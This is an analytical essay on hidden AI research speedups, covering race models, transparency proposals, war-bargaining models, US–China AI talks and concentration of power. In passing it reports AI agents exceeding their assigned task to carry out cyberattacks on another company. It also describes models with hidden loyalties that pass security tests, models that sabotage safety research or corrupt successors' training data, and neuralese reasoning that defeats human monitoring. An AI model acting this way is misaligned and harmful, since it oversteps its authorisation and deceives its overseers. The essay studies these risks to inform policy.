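| 5 | 60% | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 14% |

The argument for openness is strongest when one state is well ahead in a fairly decisive race, because publishing the gap lets the leader take more care and discourages the other state from trying to catch up. News that two rivals are level has the opposite effect unless luck matters a great deal.

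Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with one historical race for each combination of gap and secrecy, which is too few to test the model. Two of the cases differ on whether openness calms a race. The United States built up its missiles in the late 1950s partly because it overestimated a Soviet programme it couldn't see, but it also hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view.

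They conclude that public knowledge is safer in new fields and early stages of research, and private knowledge is safer in well-established fields and the final stage of a race. This is a problem for supporters of openness about AI, because developers mostly improve on their last model and the race may be nearing its end. But Anthropic has admitted that it failed to foresee accelerations in its own research, which suggests that luck still matters. As in the earlier model, capabilities are fixed, so no state gets faster during the race. The states also can't choose whether to reveal anything.

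In an extension, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its rival gets part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to AI, where a developer's unfinished or internal models can do harm whoever is ahead. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task during an evaluation and carried out cyberattacks on another company, Hugging Face.

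### Total research transparency

In the model, the prize for winning stays the same whatever the states know. Several 2026 proposals would use openness to make the prize smaller. They aim for the effect Bostrom worried about in 2017, that companies would invest less in ideas they couldn't keep to themselves.

The most ambitious proposal is part of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing developers to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. It depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI development jointly. Kokotajlo, who worked on the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that one of its principles was to stop AI projects from "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons.

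Under total research transparency, every leading project would immediately publish almost all its algorithms, code and documentation. Model weights and some training data would stay inside data centres, hidden even from the project's own researchers. Anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments on the newest models.

The AI Futures Project argues in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* that developers hurry to find better methods because methods are their main advantage over competitors. If competitors got every new method immediately, that advantage would disappear, and developers would have much less reason to hurry.

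The project's example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text so that people can catch misbehaviour. But each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. Total transparency would remove this fear, because every company would see a serious attempt as soon as it began, but it would also remove the reward for developing the method. Suppose the research costs a company 4 and would win it customers worth 10 if it alone had the method. If the company keeps the method secret, it gains 6. If every competitor gets the method immediately, no customers switch and the company loses 4.

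The project contrasts this with a system in which only government auditors see the research. Under that system, a company could still profit from neuralese and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument is weaker for methods that enlarge the whole market. A technique that made AI useful to many more businesses would still pay for itself if every company's sales grew. Companies could also compete for computers instead of methods. Plan A deals with both problems through regulation. The two governments would limit progress in algorithms directly, and most improvement would come from larger training runs under their control. The project calls transparency a second layer of defence against racing, and recommends it mainly because it would help governments and companies make better decisions.

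The project also lists the drawbacks. Methods would leak to secret projects outside the agreement, and it offers very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would escape under three different regimes:

- about 67% under total transparency
- about 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and auditors published edited reports
- about 14% if researchers could not leave or send anything out

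The paper admits a lack of security expertise but considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. The paper expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that it will happen. She had just worked on a METR report about risks at several AI companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance and could not ask a company to describe generally how it trained its models. With total transparency, she argues, a company could check whether its competitors were keeping to an agreed rule. Its researchers would have the expertise to notice a violation and the best incentive to report it. This would answer the complaint that rivals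 can't see whether the others are holding back.

She nevertheless calls it "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, she adds that Plan A would probably shrink the American advantage in computing power too. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, such as the one METR is trying to develop. Such a system could reassure companies about each other's conduct, but they would keep their methods secret from one another, so a company that found a better method would still gain an advantage.

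### Sharing the models instead of the methods

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. The developer could keep its methods secret.

Its author imagines that Anthropic's model is excellent at coding and mediocre at science, while Google DeepMind's is the reverse. Today Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake DeepMind in DeepMind's speciality. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine it with its own scientific data and stay ahead. Each company would then do better to let others pay for the best research model and spend its own money on something the others couldn't use, such as data. If every company did this, the models that speed up AI research would improve more slowly, even without an official limit on their progress.

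Companies act as though access to a rival's model matters. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5.

The proposal would change incentives less than its example suggests. Its author concedes that coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so developers would keep improving them even if they gave no advantage in research. The author also calls the proposal a rough idea and notes that the US government lacks the technical capacity to check how companies use models internally.

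Patel would instead let developers use a model for AI research only if they also release it to the public. His rule modifies a proposal by Amodei, who wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. Patel would require the developer to offer the model to the public during that wait. For example, he says Anthropic should not be able to use Mythos for AI research unless Fable, its public counterpart, has been available too.

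He expects the rule to reduce race dynamics, as well as to alert the public and governments and prevent one company from concentrating power. It would affect racing in two ways. First, if every model needs 90 days of public use before it can contribute to the next, at most about four models a year can each help build a successor, however fast the research becomes. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so the limit might already slow it down. Second, a developer that kept its best model from the public would also keep it from its own researchers, so it would gain no advantage from the widening release gap that Patel predicts. Rivals could also test the leader's models and would have less need to guess what it was hiding.

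Patel allows for an exception that weakens the second part. The public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work while American companies waited. Competitors would then learn how good the model is at other tasks, but not how much it speeds up research.

| Proposal | What a developer must share | Reason to race that it weakens | Reason to race that remains |
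|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all its methods, with everyone | A secret method brings a lead | More computers bring a lead, unless governments limit them |
| Internal model transparency | Its internal models, with rival developers | A better research model brings a lead | Better coding models bring in revenue |
| Patel's rule | Each model, with the public, for 90 days before research use | A secret model can speed up its successor at once | The developer may still have the only version that does AI research |

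### What happens when laggards catch up

Bostrom's worry about leads too short for safety work also applies to shared models. If a leader at 2x had to share its research model with a follower at 1.3x, the follower might also reach 2x, and the lead would stop growing. Supporters of openness can answer that sharing shrinks the prize for winning, which gives everyone less reason to take risks. That answer is weaker if companies believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain almost everything, because sharing today's models would barely reduce that prize.

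In two models of races between states, whether openness makes the race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could add a second source of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the wider result that a larger gap between rivals makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and less dangerous when it is low. By that result, sharing would reduce risk mainly between bitter enemies, who are the least likely to agree to it.

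Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. An AI leader might similarly offer safety techniques or commercial models to a rival that agreed not to automate its research. The 2026 proposals, by contrast, would share the leader's work with competitors that are still racing.

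Total progress could also rise. The internal model transparency proposal predicts this in the short run, because companies that had fallen behind would rejoin the race, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among many companies than among a few. In the example of the leader and the follower, the average pace would rise from 1.65x to 2x as soon as sharing began, while any fall in investment would come later, if at all. Total research transparency avoids the problem only because Plan A combines it with official limits on progress. Without those limits, publishing the same methods would make every developer faster. Patel's waiting period would slow the leader from the start, so it is the safest of the three on this point.

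Developers might also comply in name only. A company could offer rivals a weakened copy of its internal model, or charge so much for the real one that nobody used it. An inspector with access to both versions could compare them on the same tasks, but a developer could still give its own staff better tools or more computing time. Patel's rule has a similar weakness, since companies and regulators would have to agree on how far a public model may differ from the internal one. A developer may add strong safeguards to a public model to release it responsibly or to avoid sharing what the internal model can do.

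Finally, other countries may not take part. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Amodei accepts that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei allows. Supporters of internal model transparency would start with American companies, since they mainly race against one another. They expect China to join later because followers benefit most from sharing. By the same reasoning, the United States is hard to persuade because it has the most to give up.

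The American lead can keep growing even if a waiting period slows American developers. Suppose they work at 2 times the old pace, while a Chinese competitor is a year behind and still works at the old pace. If the waiting period cuts the American pace to 1.5 times, the lead after a year would be 1.5 years of progress at the old pace, instead of 2. But if the Chinese competitor worked at 1.8 times the old pace, the lead would shrink by 0.3 years annually and last a little over three years. Whether the United States could adopt such a rule alone and keep its lead therefore depends on how much AI has sped up Chinese research, which Chinese developers have the same reasons to hide.

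## Hidden speedups between states: surprise and miscalculation

Neither the United States nor China has to tell the other how fast AI is speeding up its research, so each must guess. A government that guesses too low risks strategic surprise, the discovery that a rival has a capability it did not know about. If it guesses too high, it may attack the rival to stop a breakthrough that was never close. Political scientists have used simple mathematical models to work out when hidden strength leads to war, and much of their reasoning also applies to a secret research speedup.

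### Why hidden strength makes bargaining fail

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement that gives each about what it would have won. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found only two convincing explanations for why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. A state may know things about its own strength and resolve that its rival doesn't, and have a reason to misrepresent them. Or a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting.

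Suppose that states A and B divide a prize worth 1. Each thinks a war would be an even contest and would cost it 0.1, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. Now suppose B has secretly built AI systems that raise its chance of winning to 80%. B now expects 0.7 from war, A still expects 0.4, and neither will settle for less. Their demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. If A knew the truth, it would expect only 0.1 from war, and both sides would accept any division that gave A between 0.1 and 0.3.

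B could tell A that its AI is strong, but A has little reason to believe it, because B would gain from making the same claim even if it were weak. Claims about research speed are especially easy to doubt, because even evaluators with inside access can't measure a speedup precisely. A state that is still growing stronger also has a reason to look weaker than it is, if it fears that its rival will act before it has finished doing so.

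### Acting before the balance shifts

A growing state creates a danger that Fearon calls a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Suppose two states, A and B, split a prize of 1 equally in each of ten periods, so each gets 5 in total if the split lasts. Conflict now would leave each with 0.4 a period, or 4 in total. B may have a secret programme to automate its AI research. If it does, the programme will succeed after the first period and make B so strong that A gets only 0.1 in each of the other nine. A would end up with 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

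Let q be the probability A assigns to the programme existing. Waiting is worth 5 × (1 − q) + 1.4 × q, or 5 − 3.6q. Conflict is worth 4, so A prefers conflict once q passes 1 ÷ 3.6, about 28%.

B would like to give A enough to prevent conflict, since success would bring B 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6 and conflict only 4. But even if B gave A the whole prize in the first period, A would get only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, less than half of what it would get from conflict. B would have to promise A more in later periods, and by then B would have no reason to keep the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem, more than private information, contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as a state approaches superintelligence.

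The effect of disclosure depends on how suspicious A already is.

| A's belief in the programme | If A learns nothing more | If B proves that there is no programme | If A learns that there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Waiting is worth 4.28, so peace | Waiting is worth 5, so peace | Waiting is worth 1.4, so conflict |
| 40% | Waiting is worth 3.56, so conflict | Waiting is worth 5, so peace | Waiting is worth 1.4, so conflict |

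Perfect inspection would raise the chance of conflict from zero to 20% in the first row and cut it from 100% to 40% in the second. Openness therefore helps most between states that already suspect each other.

### How much warning a rival has

A state that expects another chance to act has a reason to wait. If A keeps the peace for one period and fights in the next, it gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.1, slightly more than it would get by fighting at once. A therefore cares about the chance that B will succeed before A's next decision, and that chance depends on how fast B's research is moving.

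Suppose that each period is a year, and that A knows B's programme exists and needs four more years of progress at the old pace. A has years in which to act if B is at 1x, but only one year if B is at 4x. Fighting at once is worth 4 to A. Keeping the peace for a year and then fighting is worth 4.1 if B is slower than 4x, but only 1.4 if B is at 4x. If A can't see B's speedup, waiting a year is therefore better only while A puts the chance of 4x below about 4%. Convincing proof that B is working at 2x would remove the danger for that year.

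The proof would delay A's choice by only a year. After twelve months at double speed, B would still need progress that would have taken two years at the old pace and would now take one. A would then face the same choice, with no doubt left about the answer. A published figure can give governments time to negotiate a limit on automated research, but the danger returns if they don't use that time.

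Real analysts would be much less sure than A. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of shocks to the balance of power, drops the usual assumption that states know about a coming shift. States in its model have to estimate future capabilities from past and present ones. They still fight some wars because nobody can enforce promises, but fewer than earlier models predicted. An American analyst who saw one surprisingly good Chinese model couldn't tell a lasting speedup from a single lucky result, and might sensibly wait for the next model.

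### When the rival can decide not to start

The ten-period example assumes that B has a programme, but B chooses whether to start one. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from states' own military investments. They show that peace holds if rivals can perfectly observe the decision to invest. In the example, B knows that a visible programme would bring conflict and leave it with 4 at best, so it doesn't start one and gets 5.

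If B can hide the programme, it is tempted to finish it before A can respond, and A knows this. Suppose the programme reduces B's payoff by 1.8 and A can't detect it. If A never attacked, B would always start the programme, because it would get 8.6 − 1.8 = 6.8 instead of 5. But then A would want to attack. If A always attacked, B wouldn't start, since it would lose 1.8 for nothing, and A would have no reason to attack.

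In the only stable outcome, both states act unpredictably. B starts the programme 28% of the time, which makes waiting and attacking equally good for A. A attacks half the time, which gives B an average payoff of 4.5 whether it starts or not. In 72% of the resulting conflicts, B has no programme to stop. Both states would do better if B could show whether it had started the programme.

Debs and Monteiro find that rivals may strike without conclusive evidence, and that the more effective a preventive attack is, the more likely it is to be mistaken. In the example, if conflict gave A 0.45 a period, B would start only 14% of the time, so in 86% of the conflicts B would not have started. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

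This is the best theoretical argument for openness between states, but it fits AI imperfectly. The threat of attack deters B because B's government decides whether to invest. American developers speed up their research to win customers and beat one another, and their government has not taken control of the pace. If it can't or won't slow them, publishing their speedup shows China what is coming without deterring anyone. The situation then looks more like a shift in power from economic growth, which scholars had long considered enough to cause preventive wars. A legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, such as Amodei has proposed, would let the government decide to stop, which would bring AI closer to the case in which transparency keeps the peace.

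### Showing or hiding an advantage

A government can't use an advantage in negotiations if its rivals don't know about it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, examines military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Revealing one helps adversaries find countermeasures, while hiding it leaves them unaware of the real balance of power. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have reason to reveal these capabilities, though most earlier scholars saw little reason to do so. The case for revealing a capability is stronger if the state can duplicate it and it is doubtful that the adversary can respond.

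By these tests, the American government has a fairly good case for revealing the size of a speedup. American developers keep finding new methods, so a rival that worked out one of them would not end the advantage. China is also short of the advanced chips it would need to achieve a similar speedup.

A Chinese developer that disclosed a large speedup would face a different risk, since the United States could respond by restricting chips further. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. With a hidden speedup, Chinese AI could be closer behind than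 that gap suggests, because better methods get more from the same chips. American officials who judge China mainly by its chips are therefore more likely to be surprised.

States also reveal capabilities to mislead. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study from an American defence think tank, Mahnken explains that hiding a system delays an adversary's response, while revealing part of it can provoke the adversary to spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. A government could similarly exaggerate its AI research to make a rival waste resources. Rivals that expect this will doubt honest figures too. In the ten-period example, a bluff that raised A's belief from 20% to 30% would start a conflict over a programme that didn't exist.

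### The trouble with inspection

Two states could agree to limit automated AI research, but each would have to check that the other was complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

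The ten-period example can show how inspection might backfire. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has a programme, so it is ready for conflict. B lets in inspectors, who find nothing, and A lowers its estimate to 10%. Waiting is now worth 4.64 to A. But the inspectors have also learned where B keeps its computers and how it protects them. A can now expect 0.48 a period from conflict, or 4.8 in total, so it attacks even though B probably has no programme. If B foresees this, it keeps the inspectors out, and A takes the refusal as evidence of a programme.

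A research speedup is harder to inspect than most weapons. Satellites can find a missile silo or a large data centre, but they can't show whether the models inside are making research faster. METR needed Anthropic's secret records to estimate the company's pace of research, and thieves or saboteurs could use records like those to choose targets.

Inspectors could reveal less by certifying a single fact, such as that a country's fastest developer was below a 3x speedup, and leaving all other information on site. However, the other government would have to trust the inspectors' judgement, just as METR's readers have to trust METR's, and it would have more reason to suspect a trick. The two states could instead limit something easier to count, such as chips, but a cap on chips would not stop gains from better methods.

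### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, argue that rival states already deter one another because none could safely rush to build superintelligence. Its rivals would fear domination if it succeeded and catastrophe if it lost control of the AI, so they would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and escalating, if necessary, to attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

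The proposal resembles the open world of Debs and Monteiro, with sabotage in place of war. A state that expects its rivals to see a dash and stop it has no reason to begin. But a hidden speedup could keep rivals from seeing the dash in time. Rivals can detect nuclear tests and missile silos, but a company whose research speedup has gone from 2x to 5x may look the same from outside, with the same buildings and power consumption. Its rivals would then learn about the change only when its next models appear, and by then the company may be several models further on.

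Even a state with good spies would need to know what to look for. The strategy needs a threshold that both sides recognise, but research speeds up gradually, and it is unclear whether the threshold should be 2x, 5x or the point at which humans are no longer involved. Developers themselves struggle to say how much AI has sped up their research. METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with its assumptions, so two governments with the same data could disagree in good faith about whether a company had crossed a 2x threshold.

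Sabotage is also tempting on thin evidence because A loses less from it than from war. Suppose that it lowers A's payoff by 0.3, to 4.7, and always stops B's programme. A would then prefer sabotage to waiting if it thought the chance that B had a programme was more than about 8%. The threshold for open conflict is 28%. If sabotage led to open conflict half the time, and left A with 4 in those cases, the threshold for sabotage would be about 18%. A damaged data centre is a much smaller loss than a war, which is a fair defence of sabotage if B reacts mildly. But B might not, since it would have just been attacked, perhaps over a programme it didn't have.

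An attack on computers may also achieve little, since a state that keeps copies of its weights and methods elsewhere can start again once it has replaced the machines. A government that expected sabotage would hide its fastest projects, spread them over many sites and forbid its companies to publish their speedups, so rivals would have less of the information they needed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to agree on verification, but verification faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

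If deterrence depends on spying, the developers' weak security may even help keep the peace, because a state with a good source inside a rival's laboratories can wait for evidence before acting. If China is already stealing American models, a possibility raised on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Beijing could watch American research while Washington had to guess about Chinese research. The United States would then be more likely to attack on a false suspicion.

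### What the United States and China have agreed

Since September 2026 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to exchange some information about AI, though not about how fast it is speeding up their research. On 20 September, economic officials from the two countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. They urged the two countries to make a habit of talking before they needed to.

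The governments then published parallel statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another round of talks by or in November.

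In a speech on 10 November, Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

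Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

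| What the governments have announced | What it could help to prevent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for serious AI incidents | One side mistaking an accident for an attack | Research that speeds up without an accident |
| An exchange on testing models before release | Dangerous models reaching the public | Internal models that speed up research and may never be released |
| Human involvement in major military decisions, announced only by Bessent | An AI system starting an attack by itself | How fast either side is developing AI |

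The incident channel could still be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another Western company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a prompt warning from Washington could have reduced that suspicion. A warning is easier to believe if the two sides have used the channel before, which supports Kelly and colleagues' case for regular contact. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that governments should work them out before suffering terrible harm.

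The United States and China would need more than a telephone line to exchange speedup figures. The American government has had no regular source of such figures since Trump revoked the order that made the largest developers report on their training, so it would first have to collect them. China would have to collect figures from its own developers too, and then trust that the United States wouldn't use them to target its next chip restrictions. Abiri (2026), in a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be easier to agree on, but they wouldn't apply to a model that a developer kept for its own researchers.

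The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing for it within their economic and trade talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. It is unclear what the November round produced. Because the same officials handle trade, a dispute over chips could easily interrupt the AI talks. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

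Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. They could extend the incident channel to research speed by agreeing that each government would notify the other when AI sped up research at one of its developers by more than a certain multiple. Routine reports that no developer had passed that threshold would be easy to send and would calm a suspicious rival if it believed them. A report of a sudden jump would be the most useful, but it is also the one a government would most want to withhold, because it could convince the rival that time was running out.

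## Hidden speedups inside one company: a route to concentrated power

The American government has to guess how fast Chinese AI research is moving, and it may know little more about the research inside a company in the United States. If one company pulled far ahead of the others and few people knew, a small group could gain more power than anyone could check.

### From a fast model to a small group in control

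In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. People who tried to do this in the past needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and the soldiers and officials could refuse. AI that does their jobs would remove that check. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

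- Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which pass security tests and act on that loyalty once an army depends on them.
- Senior people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

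A secret research speedup could lead to exclusive access in four steps.

1. A developer builds a model that can do much of the work of AI research, and keeps it for its own staff.
2. The model helps to build better models, so the developer's lead over its rivals grows.
3. AI takes over more of the research, so fewer people direct it or know how fast it is going.
4. Regulators, courts, rivals and the press find out too late to object.

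Nobody in the company has to want power at the start. The founders may only want to beat a competitor, and discover later that they control something no one else can match.

Twenty of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They most often raised concerns about concentrated power and progress that speeds up out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. One of them, a scientist at a nonprofit, called this a big risk factor "because there's just less information". The sample probably overstates how common such worries are, because the interviewers sought people who had written or thought about self-improving AI.

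A closed project could go wrong even if no one in it sought power. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a model with goals of its own could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the training data of its successors. The executives might then wrongly believe they were in control.

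### How fast the lead grows

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival. Its research then runs at three times the old pace for six months, while the rival's pace stays the same. The company makes 3 × 6 = 18 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes 6. The lead is now 3 + 18 − 6 = 15 months.

More generally, a lead of L months becomes L + (a − b) × t after t months, where a is the leader's speedup and b is the rival's. The table shows that, for the same leader, the result depends heavily on b.

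| Rival's speedup | Lead after six months, in progress at the old pace | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's present position |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.5x | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2x | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 3x | 3 months | 1 month |

If a rival also reaches 3x the old pace, it is still behind by what used to be three months of progress, but it can now make that progress in one month. The leader then has less time to use its advantage than it had before either company sped up.

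The first row is therefore the worst case. It doesn't match the present, because both Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is speeding up their research. If Anthropic worked at 2x and a rival at 1.5x, a three-month lead for Anthropic would grow to six months after half a year.

A fifteen-month lead might not be enough for a company to overpower anyone. Customers would notice the difference between its models and its rivals', but governments would still have their armies and police. The argument depends on the speedup continuing until the leader's AI is far better than people at the skills Davidson and colleagues list. Another year at the same speeds would add 24 months to the lead, bringing it to 39 months. It is uncertain whether research can stay at 3x for that long, because good ideas may get harder to find or the company may run short of computers for experiments.

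### What secrecy adds at each step

A company can keep a model to itself without hiding that the model exists, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos Preview. Exclusive use therefore depends on a private company's right to choose its customers, not on secrecy.

The lead depends on secrecy only if rivals would catch up faster once they knew about the speedup. Suppose the rival in the first row learned of the 3x speedup after two months and matched it immediately. The lead would stop growing at 3 + (3 − 1) × 2 = 7 months, instead of reaching 15. A real rival would take longer to match the speedup, and might fail if it learned only the size of the speedup and not the cause.

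When one company speeds up, people who worry about a race want its rivals to stay calm, because hurried rivals cut corners on safety. But people who worry about concentrated power want rivals to respond, because competition keeps the leader in check. Publishing the methods would do the most to shrink a lead, but McCandlish says it would also feed the race. If both fears are justified, the best policy depends on which danger is closer, and a lead of a few months makes the race more pressing.

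Companies could also openly reduce the number of people in charge. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run whole research projects, humans will be the bottleneck and companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". If customers and officials knew this had happened, they could at least ask who was still supervising the work.

Secrecy matters most because it can keep others from objecting in time. Suppose a legislature needs a year to pass a law. At a 3x speedup, a company makes three years' worth of progress at the old pace in that year. If the legislature learns of the speedup six months late, the company has already made another eighteen months' worth before work on the law begins. An outside body also needs the power to act, and the SEC, for example, has no such power over AI research.

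Two existing rules bring some information to officials. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a developer uses a model, including in building other models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal models or make public. They propose figures that would help an outsider to spot the early steps towards concentrated power:

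- the share of internal computing that goes to the models doing sensitive work such as AI research
- how long those models work without human direction
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees can use the models, and how senior they are

Charnock and colleagues accept that news that a developer had shifted many of its computers to internal use could push rivals to speed up. They suggest that developers publish summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This would give a regulator enough information to object, but it would not alert competitors or voters.

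Telling the government is not a complete safeguard, since officials could misuse the AI themselves. A president with exclusive use of a company's best model would be a greater danger to democracy than a chief executive with the same access. Publishing the speedup would not reveal a hidden loyalty in the model, so auditors would have to examine the model itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, rules against misuse, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no single group has them alone.

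### Why the secret might not hold

The cost of building AI makes it hard for a company to operate in secret. Anthropic, for example, needs customers and investors to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Customers' use of a model may also supply training data that a developer can't produce by itself. Keeping its whole research programme secret would therefore ruin a company in this position.

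Hiding only its best model would cost a company much less than hiding all of them, because it could still sell the weaker ones. It could also offer limited access to a few clients that pay extremely well for expert thinking, such as trading firms, or trade on its own account. Investors might accept slower user growth if they believed that something far more valuable was coming, but the company would have to tell them enough to convince them, and any of them could leak it. A government could provide the money instead, but then its officials would know. The need for money therefore makes a company's ambitions hard to hide, though the size of its speedup would be somewhat easier to hide.

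Large computing sites are visible, and the biggest draw as much power as a city. But companies would finish most of the construction before the fastest period of research began. Suppose a developer then moves chips from serving customers to research, raising the share used for research from 30% to 60%. Its researchers now have twice as many chips, but satellite photographs look the same. An analyst might notice that the company owned far more chips than its public products needed, but that would require estimating how much computing the products used. The estimate would be difficult, and more efficient models would free chips for research without any loss of service.

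The other main objection is that rivals are too close behind for any company to pull far ahead. Progress may speed up steadily instead of jumping, and a cheap model can already do much of what an expensive one does, so a small advantage in intelligence may bring little profit or power. Several companies might be automating their research at the same time. If only one or two companies had enough computers to automate their research, governments would at least know whom to watch.

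This is a good objection to the 15-month example, which assumes that the rival doesn't speed up at all, but it is a weaker reason to expect a warning. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months. At 1x, each release brings six months of progress, but at 3x it brings eighteen. Employees would see their tools improve gradually while the public saw sudden leaps. Even governments that knew which company to watch would need inside access, because the evidence METR needed was in Anthropic's internal records.

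### How many people know

No leading developer has published the number of employees who know its true speedup. The evidence about Anthropic suggests that many people there know some of what goes into the speedup, but few know the overall figure. Most of its employees can use the new internal models, but METR believed that two researchers knew more than anyone else there about measuring the speedup.

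An ordinary employee who spoke out could therefore reveal that a powerful model existed, but might be badly wrong about the speedup. For example, a journalist who reported the 12x figure from Anthropic's staff polls as the company's research speedup would have given a number about six times METR's estimate.

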